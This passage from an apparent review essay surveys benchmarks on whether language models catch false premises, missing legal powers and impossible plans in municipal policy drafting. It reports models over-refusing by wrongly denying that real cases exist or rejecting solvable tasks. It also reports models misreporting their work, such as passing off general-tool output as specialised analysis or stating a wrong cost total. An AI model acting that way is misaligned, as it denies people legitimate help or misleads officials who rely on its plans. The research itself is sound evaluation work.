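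Wang and colleagues conclude that the checker rejects whatever it cannot verify. Their instructions may have encouraged this by allowing only the answers "true" and "false". A checker without access to Northport's housing code has no good basis for either answer. It might well reject both the true claim that the health department can inspect rented homes and the false claim that the department can order heat pumps. With a third option, "not known", the official could at least see which points to look up.

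Breaking a request into parts makes a weak checker worse, because each part is another chance for a false alarm. Gemini did best on simple facts about people and things, with web search switched on, but even there it accepted only 76% of true presuppositions. Suppose an official asks for a letter telling landlords when inspectors will visit. The request presupposes that Northport has a health department, that the department employs inspectors, and that they may enter rented homes. All three are true. If the checker's errors were independent, the chance that it would accept all three is

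0.76³ ≈ 0.44

so it would wrongly object to this ordinary request more than half the time.

More documents did not reliably help. On the simple facts, Meta's Llama 3 8B accepted 23% of true presuppositions with no documents and 44% with the four most relevant passages, but only 13% with all the available passages. This is some reason to give a small model the few relevant sections of a city's code rather than all of it, although finding those sections is a large part of the work.

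The best method also depends on how common faulty questions are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions people had asked chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13%. They found that answering directly scored best overall on that mix, because the other methods lowered scores mainly on the sound 87%.

They may be a little too pessimistic about the alternatives. The last row of the table comes from a prompt that an automatic procedure tuned on both faulty and sound questions. This prompt corrected many more false presuppositions than direct answering did and spoiled few sound questions. If 13% of the cancer questions are assumed to be faulty, Gemini scores about the same with either method. Wang and colleagues note that the share of faulty questions may be higher in fields such as law, where lay users know less. A higher share would favour the tuned prompt.

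### False premises about the law

In the first of the legal tests, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked four older models about real American cases but built a falsehood into each question. They asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented in that case, or for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled. The table gives the share of questions for which each model supplied the impossible information.

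| Model | False dissent, Supreme Court | False dissent, appeals courts | False overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 41% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

Llama 2's near-perfect score is misleading because the model often rejected the premise by stating that the case or the judge did not exist, when both were real. In a separate test, it denied the existence of 16 to 30% of real cases, and of all of them when the prompt included three worked examples. This is an early example of the trade-off that Wang and colleagues measured two years later, and only the questions about real cases revealed it.

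Later in 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial research tools that search legal databases before they answer. Their paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, used 202 questions, including 22 with false premises. In one example, a tool answered a question about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, by offering a real opinion by another judge. The link worked, so a lawyer who checked only that the citation was real would have found nothing wrong.

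The problem still appears in newer legal tests. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) included false premises in a test of nine models on Islamic law. Six models accepted more than 40% of them, and the worst accepted 86%. Adding worked examples to the prompt slightly increased acceptance. Models that did better on the rest of the test tended to accept fewer false premises (a correlation of −0.87), which suggests that knowledge of the law helps a model reject them. But with only nine models, some other difference between strong and weak models could explain the correlation.

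The most recent test, Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), used 5,314 passages from American judgments, each of which cites an earlier case. The model has to pick the *holding*, the legal point for which the court cited that case, from a list. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from elsewhere, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six chatbot-style models still picked a holding in 38 to 86% of those passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often, in 38%, compared with 67% for GPT-6 Luna and 81% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

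Most of these models were small, cheap and run on low reasoning settings, so larger ones might do better. But the task was easier than the Northport official's question in one respect, because the list included "none of these" as an option, while a request to draft a scale of fines contains no such cue.

Demir also tested *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, called Jev, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the altered passages, but it answered "none" in 26% of the passages that did contain the right holding. Every chatbot made that second mistake in fewer than 8% of those passages.

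Combining two models gave a better trade-off. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all passages to 9.4%, but the share unnecessarily sent to a person for review rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A city might accept that, since an official can look up a power in an hour and a void order could take months in court.

The percentages from these legal tests can't be read as a trend because the studies scored responses differently. Dahl and colleagues gave a model credit whenever it didn't supply the false information. Magesh and colleagues accepted either a correction or a refusal that mentioned the lack of relevant sources. Taranukhin and Shwartz would fail many of the refusals that the other two groups passed.

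### From answering questions to drafting plans

Models tend to go along with a confident request, and making them more suspicious tends to produce false alarms. These findings probably carry over to plans, since both have appeared in several fields and with many models, and institutional powers seem unlikely to be an exception.

These rates do not carry over to municipal codes. Most of the questions have answers in well-known sources such as Wikipedia or published judgments, which models may have seen in training, while a small city's code is much more obscure. Dahl and colleagues found that models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about the lowest federal courts, and a municipal code is more local still. If the best models reject false premises because they know the facts, even a very strong model may do badly on a code it has never seen.

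A request can also rest on a misconception about how to solve a problem. *XYBench* (2026) tests for these misconceptions, which a check for false statements cannot find. For example, an official might ask for a draft order requiring heat pumps because she thinks an order is the way to make homes warmer. A helpful reply would point her to the notices the department can lawfully send.

The largest difference is that the model often supplies the false assumption itself when it writes a plan. A council could have obtained the whole Northport plan by asking for "a plan to make rented homes warmer in winter", which assumes nothing false about anyone's powers. The two-stage method would correctly pass that request, so someone would have to apply the method to each step of the finished plan to catch the faults.

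*Know Your Limits* (2026) tested legal reasoning by asking models whether a conclusion followed from a text, contradicted it, or was left open by it. Their most common error was to treat an open conclusion as one that followed, by assuming something that was not in the text. A model could make the same error by reading "the health department is responsible for housing conditions" and concluding that "the department may order heat pumps".

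Formal logic software tended to make the opposite error, marking conclusions as open because the text left some condition unstated. Human annotators also had trouble telling whether a conclusion followed or was left open, and most of their disagreements were about this. Anyone who checks a plan against a broadly worded city code will face the same difficulty.

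## Experiments: do models notice that a plan cannot work?

A request can be accurate in every detail and still ask for something impossible. Suppose Northport's council tells a model that it has six inspectors who can each make five visits a day, and asks for a schedule for visiting all 12,000 rented homes in 60 working days. A good reply would begin with the fact that no schedule can do this.

Three studies from 2026 tested whether models notice that a plan cannot work. They use deliveries, timetables and computer tasks in which a missing object, a missing tool or a tight limit makes the goal impossible. None of them is about public bodies.

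### A hidden formal version of each task

Researchers can score such a test only if they know whether a workable plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, whose definition of a valid plan underlies the four-part condition, find this out by writing each task twice. The first version is in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. It lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal, and what must be true before each action and what changes after it. The second version describes the same task in plain English, and the language model sees only this version.

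A program then runs the language model's plan through the formal version step by step and finds the first action the rules do not allow. Because the formal version is complete, a program can also search every situation the allowed actions can lead to and determine whether any plan can work.

The English text had to avoid revealing the answer. GPT-5 wrote it from the formal version, with instructions to describe the scene without comment. If a robot's gripper was holding a ball, the text could mention this but could not add that the gripper was therefore unable to pick up another. The researchers then checked the texts by hand.

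The researchers wrote 50 tasks in five domains: stacking blocks, moving balls with a two-gripper robot, delivering packages, assigning internet traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds. Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones, made by slightly changing solvable tasks. For example, one unsolvable task requires a tower whose blocks are in a circular order, and in another, a server has less capacity than the traffic it must handle.

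In the delivery tasks, trucks carry packages within one city and cannot leave it, while aeroplanes fly between airports. The researchers made one of these tasks unsolvable by removing the only truck in the destination city. An aeroplane can still bring the package to that city's airport, but nothing can carry it from there to its address. The task text lists every truck and its location, so a reader can find the gap by asking which vehicle makes the last trip. A reader of the Northport plan could similarly find the missing ombudsman by asking who will collect the fines, but would need a full list of the city's offices.

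### Four older models

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, in versions from July and August 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, from early 2025. When the paper came out in October 2026, the OpenAI models were more than two years old and the Google models more than a year and a half old. The researchers deliberately chose non-reasoning models because they wanted to test prompting methods that others had designed for such models.

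In 1,200 of the 1,800 runs, the model had to submit a complete plan. In the other 600, it acted as an agent, taking one action at a time, and any action the rules did not allow ended the run. Every prompt explained how to declare a task unsolvable.

GPT-4o got the best result on the solvable tasks, 31 of 40 (78%), when it planned in advance and reasoned step by step before answering. As an agent, it was again the best model but solved only 16 of 40. Acting should have been no harder than planning, because an agent could have worked out a full plan first and then carried it out within its allowance of moves. The researchers think the agents did worse because they committed to actions before they had a complete plan.

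The models flagged few of the unsolvable tasks:

| | Planning in advance | Acting step by step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on unsolvable tasks | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| Correctly flagged | 22 | 10 | 32 (8.9%) |

Even this total overstates the models' performance, since 13 of the 32 correct flags came from one task, in which the robot could never pick up a ball. On the two unsolvable delivery tasks, the models raised one correct flag in 72 runs.

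The *detection rate* is the share of impossible tasks that a model flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of possible tasks that it wrongly flags. These models raised one false alarm in 1,440 runs on possible tasks, so when one of them declared a task impossible, it was almost certainly right. But because the models wrote a plan in nearly every case, a user who received one learned almost nothing about whether a workable plan existed.

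Depending on the prompting method, 46 to 64% of the advance plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions did not hold. Only 1.3% were malformed, the category that includes plans with non-existent objects. Given a full list of objects, the models rarely invented one, but they often used a real one in a way the rules did not allow. If the same holds for public bodies, giving a model a list of Northport's offices would probably prevent the imaginary ombudsman in step 2, but it might do little about step 1, in which a real department issues an order it has no power to issue.

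With only ten unsolvable tasks and one run of each setup, small differences between methods mean little. The low detection rate is more reliable, because none of the four models flagged more than four of the ten tasks under any method.

### Newer models on everyday problems

*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested much newer models on 1,000 planning problems in Bangla about everyday life in Bangladesh, such as ferry journeys, garment factory shifts and the distribution of relief rice. Each prompt stated that its names, dates and rules were fictional, so a model could not rely on remembered facts.

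Of the 1,000 problems, 256 have no solution. The annotators wrote each of these by taking a solvable problem and tightening one quantity, deadline, capacity or rule until no plan worked, preferably by a small margin. In one problem, a student has to print her admission card before an exam. The shop opens at 8:00, printing takes 10 minutes and the journey takes 25, so she can arrive at 8:35 at the earliest. She can sit the exam if the gate closes at 8:45, but no plan works if it closes at 8:30. Northport's shortage of inspectors is the same kind of obstacle, but much more obvious.

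The table shows six of the eleven setups that Masud and colleagues tested.

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without reasoning | 64.1% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.3% | 0.8% |

GPT-6.1 Sol missed only one impossible problem. Its plan exceeded the budget of 61,799 taka by one taka but listed the total cost as 60,300, so a reader who trusted that figure would have thought the plan was 1,499 taka under budget.

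As in the tests of false presuppositions, a model with a good detection rate can also raise many false alarms. Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning found almost two-thirds of the impossible problems, but it answered "infeasible" to nearly half of all problems. About 164 of those answers were right and about 305 were wrong, so roughly one in three was correct. GPT-6 Luna's "infeasible" answers were right in about 236 cases and wrong in about 19, so more than nine in ten were correct.

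Training can make the score even more misleading. When Masud and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model on correct answers, its detection rate on new problems rose from zero to 95.2%. But it also rejected 89.5% of the solvable problems, and its share of correct plans rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned the one short answer that all the impossible problems share.

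Harder problems, which had more constraints and relevant facts, generally lowered the share of correct plans more than the detection rate. GPT-6 Luna produced the right plan for 96.0% of easy solvable problems and 69.0% of hard ones. For Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning, the share of correct plans fell from 91.6% to 59.6%, while the detection rate fell only from 96.0% to 90.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol's detection rate stayed at 99% or above.

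One likely reason is that a single conflict can show that a problem is impossible, whereas a plan has to satisfy every constraint. The scoring also widened the gap, because a plan counted as correct only if it matched the one best answer, including the tie-breaking rules. A workable but slightly expensive plan therefore scored nothing, while a correct answer of "infeasible" had no such details to get wrong.

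### Why the results differ so much

The older models flagged under a tenth of the impossible tasks, while the best newer ones flagged over nine-tenths. Both research teams gave models an explicit way to answer "impossible" in every prompt, so that option cannot explain the gap. It may still have raised the detection rates in both studies, and an official who asks a chatbot for a plan is unlikely to include it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also told models planning in advance to prefer actions they could justify if unsure, which may have encouraged some to submit a plan instead of answering "impossible."

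Reasoning explains more than a model's age or size does. Masud and colleagues ran the same Qwen3.5-27B model with reasoning off and on, which kept age and size constant. Turning reasoning on raised the detection rate from 64.1% to 90.2% and lowered the false alarm rate from 41.0% to 2.0%.

The effect of a model's age is harder to separate from other factors. Without reasoning, the recent Qwen model flagged far more impossible problems than Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, both from 2024, but it also raised far more false alarms. It answered "infeasible" more often but was not much better at judging when that was true. Reasoning alone may not be enough either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, recognised only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking tasks.

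The remaining factor is the format of the tasks. The two studies cannot show how much it matters, because no model was given both tests. GPT-4o, however, was also tested in a third study, with very different tasks.

### Four ways to make a task impossible

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 100 solvable tasks for agents that use software tools and made four impossible versions of each. They tested twelve models, the newest from late 2025, on the resulting 400 cases. The table gives the share of cases in which the models correctly refused.

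| What the researchers did | Example | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added contradictory constraints | Save a setting only after a check by a service that is out of order | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| Removed images | Audit the lighting in a bedroom photo that is not attached | 11% | 47% | 89% |
| Removed tools | Find a pizza place on a map website without a tool for clicking | 2% | 36% | 75% |
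| Withheld information | Send a text to an email address mentioned only in a phone call | 6% | 33% | 65% |

The models did best on contradictory constraints, but the problem was more or less spelled out in those requests. Sun and colleagues told a language model to rewrite the requests and state explicitly that the task could not be completed without the missing tool or data. Even so, the tested models carried on in more than a quarter of cases on average.

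When information was missing, a model could pass by refusing or by asking for it. Models failed by guessing the missing value, falling back on a generic plan or inserting a placeholder. One plan used a placeholder for a discount that the user had negotiated privately. This placeholder has much the same effect as "the tenants' ombudsman" in Northport's plan, because each plan names something missing and its later steps treat it as if it were there.

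Models that failed after losing a tool often tried to do the job with another one. One request required specialised tools for analysing the humour of a meme. The model planned to use general tools for reading and describing images, then presented the result as if it had come from the specialised ones. A city plan would contain the same mistake if it assigned the work of a regulator the city lacks to the department with the most similar role and described the outcome as a regulatory decision.

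GPT-5 did best overall, correctly refusing 284 of 400 tasks. But a model that did well on one kind of gap could do badly on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 75% of the tasks with missing tools and only 11% of those with missing images, while Qwen3-VL-32B refused 29% and 84%, respectively. A good score on any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice a missing legal power.

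GPT-4o refused 211 of the 400 tasks, or 53%. In the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, it flagged unsolvable tasks in only 14 of 90 runs, or 16%. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o and different instructions, but a difference this large suggests that the form of the task matters a lot. A request that mentions a broken service gives the model a cue, while in the delivery task the model has to infer that the missing truck matters.

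The refusal rates in Sun and colleagues' study are harder to interpret because their general planning prompt told models to assume that the request was solvable, and the paper includes no separate prompt for impossible tasks. The sample refusals follow a fixed format, so the models probably also received instructions on how to refuse. If they were still told to assume a solution, they may have refused less often than they would have without that instruction.

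All 400 cases are also impossible, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In another part of the benchmark, with 300 tasks, a tool broke down but a substitute was available, so giving up was the wrong response. No model gave up on more than 2% of these tasks, which is some evidence that the models don't simply refuse everything.

### Tools that look suitable but lack the function

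In another part of the benchmark, Sun and colleagues added tools that belonged to the right subject but could not do the job. For one task, which required the earliest citation count for an academic paper, they added CitationTrendAnalyzer, a tool described as returning trends and not specific counts. A model that had answered correctly without this tool chose it once it was available.

The health department in step 1 of the Northport plan is a similar case, since it exists but lacks the power the plan assumes. In the experiment, the tool's description included its limits, but a request for a housing plan is unlikely to list what the health department may not do.

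When the models had to write a full plan in advance, the extra tools cut GPT-5's share of correct plans from 77.3% to 55.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 79.3% to 67.0%. The problem is probably smaller than those drops suggest, because the judge, also a language model, was told to fail any plan that used an added tool, even if the tool did no harm. One of GPT-5's plans failed because it unnecessarily looked up a fish's classification. In a city plan, an unnecessary step might waste an afternoon, but that is less serious than a step that relies on a missing power, which can stop the plan altogether.

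### Asking a model to check its own plan

An obvious precaution is to have a model review a plan before anyone acts on it. In one design that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested with their agents, a second call to the same model approved or rejected each action in advance. On solvable tasks, 66% of runs ended in a forbidden action with the reviewer and 67% without it. In 40 runs on unsolvable tasks, this design produced no correct flags. The reviewer saw only what the first call had seen and could not look anything up.

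Sun and colleagues got better results when they told the reviewer what to look for. They gave models a list of six types of error, including broken constraints, missing prerequisites and misused tools, and asked them to revise complete plans. For InternVL3.5-241B, a large open model, the share of correct plans was:

| Type of review | Correct plans |
|---|---|
| No review | 22.0% |
| The model reviews its own plan without the list | 28.7% |
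| The model reviews its own plan with the list | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviews the plan with the list | 60.0% |

The same kind of self-review made this model worse at choosing a single next action, with or without the list. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer recommended skipping a step to save time, even though a later calculation depended on it.

These reviews used solvable tasks, so they measure how well a model can repair a plan, not whether it can tell that no valid plan exists. They still give officials a reason to ask a model about specific faults in a draft, such as missing powers, rather than whether the plan looks right.

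### When the facts are not in the request

In all three studies, the model either has the facts that make the task impossible or can see that information it needs is missing. The delivery task lists every truck. The exam problem gives the opening time, the closing time and the length of the journey. A request that mentions "the email address from our phone call" makes it clear that the address is missing.

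Formal planning problems usually rely on a *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything not stated in the description as false. If the description lists no truck in the destination city, there is no truck there. This assumption does not work for ordinary requests to a chatbot. A council that asks for a plan to make rented homes warmer does not list its offices. Northport has a health department but no tenants' ombudsman, and the request mentions neither. A model would reject almost any plan if it assumed that unmentioned bodies did not exist, but it could easily write the Northport plan if it accepted every plausible one.

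The model therefore has to realise that it needs to look the facts up, and then do so. Kingsland's ordinance contained no sign that "heavy industrial" needed checking.

The study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues provides some evidence on whether models check facts without a specific reminder. Its agents could ask for the current state of the task at any time, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. They checked before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the runs in which an agent acted at all, it never checked.

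An agent that kept track of its actions perfectly would not have needed these checks, because it could work out the current state from those actions and the original description. But the agents were far from perfect at this, and most failed runs ended in a forbidden action that a check would have exposed. Newer agents may check more often, but the experiments by Masud and colleagues cannot show whether they do, because the problems contained all the necessary facts and left the models nothing to look up.

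Checking was also much easier in these experiments than it would be in a real city, because a single request gave the agent a complete and correct account of the situation. Kingsland's own list of zoning districts, for example, is incomplete, so an agent that consulted only that list could reject a sound plan.

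## Expert ratings of AI-written policy proposals

No city has a complete set of rules like those of the delivery tasks, so researchers who study realistic policy advice usually ask experts or another model to judge it. Their studies are closer to government work than the delivery tasks are, but the raters mostly judged how useful, concrete or attractive the advice was. None of the researchers describes asking raters to look up whether the responsible body had the power to act.

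Most of the advice came from models released in 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models perform. But the rating questions would have the same gaps whichever model wrote the advice.

### Is it actionable, yes or no?

*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. The researchers extracted passages of evidence from these reports, along with the reports' recommendations based on that evidence. GPT-4o then wrote its own recommendations from the same evidence.

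Five experts with experience of government policymaking rated 240 of the model's recommendations. They scored each one from 1 to 3 on fluency, coherence, relevance to the evidence and similarity to the human recommendation. They also judged whether or not each was "actionable", meaning that it had a practical application and "could be implemented as part of a policy".

Experts rated about 60% of the recommendations as actionable when the model received only instructions and evidence, and about 57% when the prompt also contained a worked example. In the first setup, coherence scores averaged between 2.89 and 2.97 out of 3, depending on the type of report, so the experts were judging whether a recommendation was actionable separately from how well it was written.

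It is harder to tell whether 60% is a good result, because Edwards and colleagues give no pass rate for the human-written recommendations, which might have done no better. They also don't break down the rejections by reason, so a rejected recommendation could have been vague, too expensive or beyond the agency's powers.

Recommendations that assume powers an agency lacks may be fairly rare in this material. The reports look back at how agencies did their work, and many recommendations are for an agency to do its existing job better. One human-written example is that social work services should clarify who carries out annual reviews of people in care homes, and when. An agency seldom needs a new law to make this kind of improvement, although it may need more staff.

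Edwards and colleagues leave "feasibility within specific institutional settings" to future work. This is close to the question a reviewer asks when checking whether a plan assumes powers an institution does not have.

### How an order without legal force could pass

Suppose an expert reads a report about cold rented homes in Northport, followed by step 1 of the plan as a recommendation: "The health department should order landlords to fit heat pumps." The expert answers "yes" because the sentence is fluent and coherent, responds to the evidence, and has a practical application, since heat pumps exist and installers know how to fit them. A city could also make such orders part of its housing policy if the law allowed them.

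Northport's health department still has no power to issue the order. The phrase "could be implemented as part of a policy" does not specify who would implement it or under which law, so the expert has not misread the question. The department could issue the order if state law changed. The definition therefore applies equally to a power that a plan openly proposes and one that it assumes without saying so.

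An expert could find the problem by looking for the legal provision that would authorize the step, as a careful official reviewer would. An expert who relies on general experience instead judges how practical the step sounds. That experience may even mislead them, because someone who has worked in a city where the health department does have this power would have good reason to find the step realistic.

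If raters prefer decisive measures, they might score the lawful versions of the step lower. "The department should send landlords notices about cold homes" sounds weak beside an order. "The council should ask the state legislature to let the department require heat pumps" sounds slow, and the legislature may refuse.

### Experts can prefer a plan that they find harder to carry out

*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (Ke, Zhou and Zhao, 2025) provides some evidence of such a preference. The researchers removed the recommendations from ten articles in a Chinese journal on social security. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then wrote replacements without web search. Three experts ranked the two models' recommendations and the original ones without knowing who had written which.

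The experts also commented freely on each set. Ke and colleagues gave them no list of criteria, such as feasibility, because a list might have steered the results. DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten articles and GPT-4o came last on nine, with the human authors usually in between.

The researchers then sorted the comments under the eight most common strengths and the eight most common weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 did better than the human authors on systematic design, specific measures and numerical targets, but worse on control of costs and risks and on how easily officials could put its proposals into practice. The experts ranked its proposals first even though their comments identified more obstacles to carrying them out. Only the free comments showed this trade-off, which an overall ranking can hide.

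Several of the weaknesses concern capacity or cooperation, including high cost, difficult coordination between departments and trouble with local implementation, but none concerns a lack of legal authority. The experts may have found no such fault, may not have looked for one, or may have mentioned it too rarely for it to be included, since the researchers kept only the most common complaints. The weaknesses do include "slow effect", a criticism that could apply to a plan that depends on a legislature first granting a power.

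DeepSeek-R1's plan for insuring delivery riders is detailed but does not always establish who has the authority to carry it out. It proposes revising China's labour law, which is a sound way to seek a new power. But it also calls for fines of two to three times the unpaid contributions on companies that evade their duties as employers, without naming the body that would impose the fines or the law that would allow them. That authority may already exist, but a rater could not tell from the published summary.

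The plan includes a feasibility assessment, according to which the costs are controllable, the technology is mature and there will be little resistance. The assessment does not cover legal powers. A busy reader could easily take it as a sign that somebody had checked the plan, but the same model wrote both.

Ke and colleagues treat this level of detail as a strength, and for many purposes it is. But step 4 of the Northport plan is impossible because of one of its details, "12,000 homes in 60 working days".

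The comparison may also have been a little unfair to the human authors. To disguise who had written what, the researchers condensed the authors' paragraphs into bullet points, using DeepSeek-R1 for the first version. People checked that the bullet points kept the original meaning, but the condensing may have removed some of the authors' explanations of how their measures would work.

### What local knowledge adds

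A second study that relied on rankings, *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is about homelessness. It used GPT-4.1 to write 170 scenarios, each with four possible policies. One expert each from Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, Indiana, ranked the policies in ten scenarios about their own city. The researchers told them there was no single correct answer and to draw on local knowledge and their own ethical views. The experts therefore ranked the policies by preference, and nobody rated their feasibility.

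One Johannesburg scenario, about an open-air drug scene, illustrates the difference. The local expert ranked a surge in policing first. GPT-4.1 ranked it last and chose a supervised site for drug use, which it predicted would save the most lives. Le Coz and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a disagreement over whether to prioritize restoring order or protecting health.

But the scenarios present dilemmas for a non-profit organisation, and the researchers told the models to answer as its decision-makers. A non-profit can't send police onto the streets, though it could ask the city to do so. It would probably also need official permission to open a site for drug use. Ranking the four options doesn't reveal either problem, because one option always comes first, even if the organisation lacks the power to carry out any of them.

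The researchers also tested some of the chosen policies in a computer simulation of homeless people in Barcelona. GPT-4.1's choices generally met the simulated people's needs better than the expert's. For each policy, a language model changed the rules for how the simulated people behave, as if the policy were already in force. The results can therefore indicate what a policy might achieve, but not whether anyone could adopt it.

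The study offers some evidence that local context matters. When the researchers told four other models to consider the local setting, the models' first choices generally overlapped more with the Johannesburg expert's. The human experts also considered tensions specific to their cities, involving ethnicity in South Africa and religious minorities in South Bend. Le Coz and colleagues sensibly recommend working with local experts to adapt models' advice, but their experiment did not test whether this makes proposals more feasible.

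*Street-Level AI* (2025) reports a wider gap between models and local practice. Models ranked people in need of homelessness services, and their rankings had almost no correlation, and sometimes a negative one, with the scoring systems that officials use. The rankings were also worse than those systems at predicting who received help. The paper attributes these results to the models lacking the unwritten expertise of caseworkers.

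Local knowledge can also expose a lack of capacity. In the Chinese study, GPT-4o recommended more community care with more professional staff. Ke and colleagues objected that China is already short of three million qualified care workers, and that the existing ones are unevenly distributed. A rater who did not know this could have found the recommendation sensible. It has the same kind of fault as Northport's 12,000 visits, but the text does not include the number that would reveal it.

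Someone who knows a place well may not know its law. An experienced caseworker may know which landlords respond to a telephone call but not whether the health department has the power to order building works, while a city lawyer may know the department's powers but not the landlords. A single "local expert" could therefore catch a plan's practical faults and miss its legal ones, or the reverse.

It is also unclear how much training suited to local conditions helps a model. Ke and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o partly because its training suited Chinese conditions. But DeepSeek-R1, unlike GPT-4o, also reasons before it answers, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

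### When a model does the rating

Ke and colleagues limited their study to ten articles partly because experts are expensive. A model can rate thousands of texts, but it needs something to compare them with.

*Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on turning scientific papers into policy briefs, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged. One of the four criteria for a complete brief was actionability, meaning that its implications were "concrete, tied to evidence, and useful for policy". Wu and colleagues found that the models' recommendations tended to be vague and weakly supported.

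This criterion can catch a recommendation that the research doesn't support, but it is unlikely to catch one that exceeds an institution's legal powers. If a paper showed that heat pumps make rented homes warmer, a brief telling health departments to require them could score well, because the paper would support the benefit and probably wouldn't mention anyone's powers. Training models to raise this score could produce recommendations that are more concrete but assume just as many powers that institutions lack.

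Some researchers have models play the people a policy affects. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a strategy against violent crime that a model drafted and revised over several rounds of comments from simulated stakeholders. The result was more detailed and closer to the evidence than a strategy written from a single request. RAND considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion among people. That caution seems especially right for legal powers, because a simulated official can object that a power is missing only if the model learned of that limit in training or the prompt mentions it.

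### The closest approach to checking powers

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) comes closest to checking whether institutions have the powers a text assumes, although it covers justifications for bills and no human expert rated the results. Lucau and Voicu had six models write the likely official justification for each of 15 proposed changes to Romanian law, five times each, which gave 450 texts. A model then compared each text with the real memorandum that accompanied the bill and scored it from 1 to 5.

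The factual alignment score measures whether the facts, statistics, references to laws and names of institutions agree with the memorandum, so an invented agency or article number should lower it. Another score measures how many of the official arguments the model found.

| Model | Arguments covered | Factual alignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
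| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 3.75 |

All six models did better on arguments than on facts. The gap was widest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to find the right kinds of argument but fill them with invented article numbers, wrong dates or non-existent institutional references. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because readers are less likely to check a text that follows the conventions of an official memorandum.

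Even this comparison does not show whether institutions have the powers a proposal assumes. A memorandum explains why the sponsors want a law but may not set out what each institution is already allowed to do. Citing a real legal article would not prove that the article grants the power, as the EU's first ban on tobacco advertising showed.

The models did best on bills that implemented EU directives or amended procedures, averaging 4.53 for overall similarity to the memorandum. They averaged only 3.93 on a bill that set aside money for a particular religious institution. Lucau and Voicu attribute the difference to training data. They argue that it contains many justifications for EU directives but very little about the politics behind an unusual Romanian bill, so the models fill the gap with plausible general reasons.

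They inferred this from the pattern of scores and did not examine the models' training data. Memoranda about EU directives also follow a standard form, so they may be easier for anyone to guess. A Romanian lawyer without inside information might struggle with the religious institution too, but no people attempted the task. Either explanation is a reason to be more suspicious of a model's advice on unusual local matters.

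Lucau and Voicu also argue that a judge without local knowledge is likely to miss such errors. They did not compare judges with and without that knowledge, and they leave an experiment with legislative staff to later work. Their own judge did identify Claude Haiku 4.5 as weak on facts, presumably because it had the official memorandum. The right document may therefore make up for some missing local knowledge.

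That judge was lenient, however. It never gave a score below 3, and it gave Llama 3.3 70B exactly 4 for its arguments in 97% of cases. It also tended to give longer texts higher scores (correlation 0.56). Such a judge might barely penalise a long, otherwise competent plan for assuming one power the institution lacks.

### Scoring what a proposal is about

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Harvard Kennedy School, presents a tool for scoring laws and bills about AI, whoever wrote them. The tool scores a text under five headings (safety, national security, civil rights, antitrust and industrial policy), using 31 more detailed criteria. Legal authority and administrative capacity are not among the headings. Enforcement capacity comes up under antitrust, but the tool's design limits what a score there could mean.

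The tool splits a text into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model converts each passage, and the definition of each criterion, into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a passage *p* and a criterion *r*, the tool calculates

similarity = (p · r) / (|p| |r|)

The result is higher when the two are closer in meaning, and the passage with the highest result determines the text's score on that criterion.

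Carvão and colleagues state that the tool measures whether a text discusses a subject "rather than legal operative force", and that it does not distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts it. "The department may order heat pumps" and "the department may not order heat pumps" would probably get similar scores, although only the first gives the department a power.

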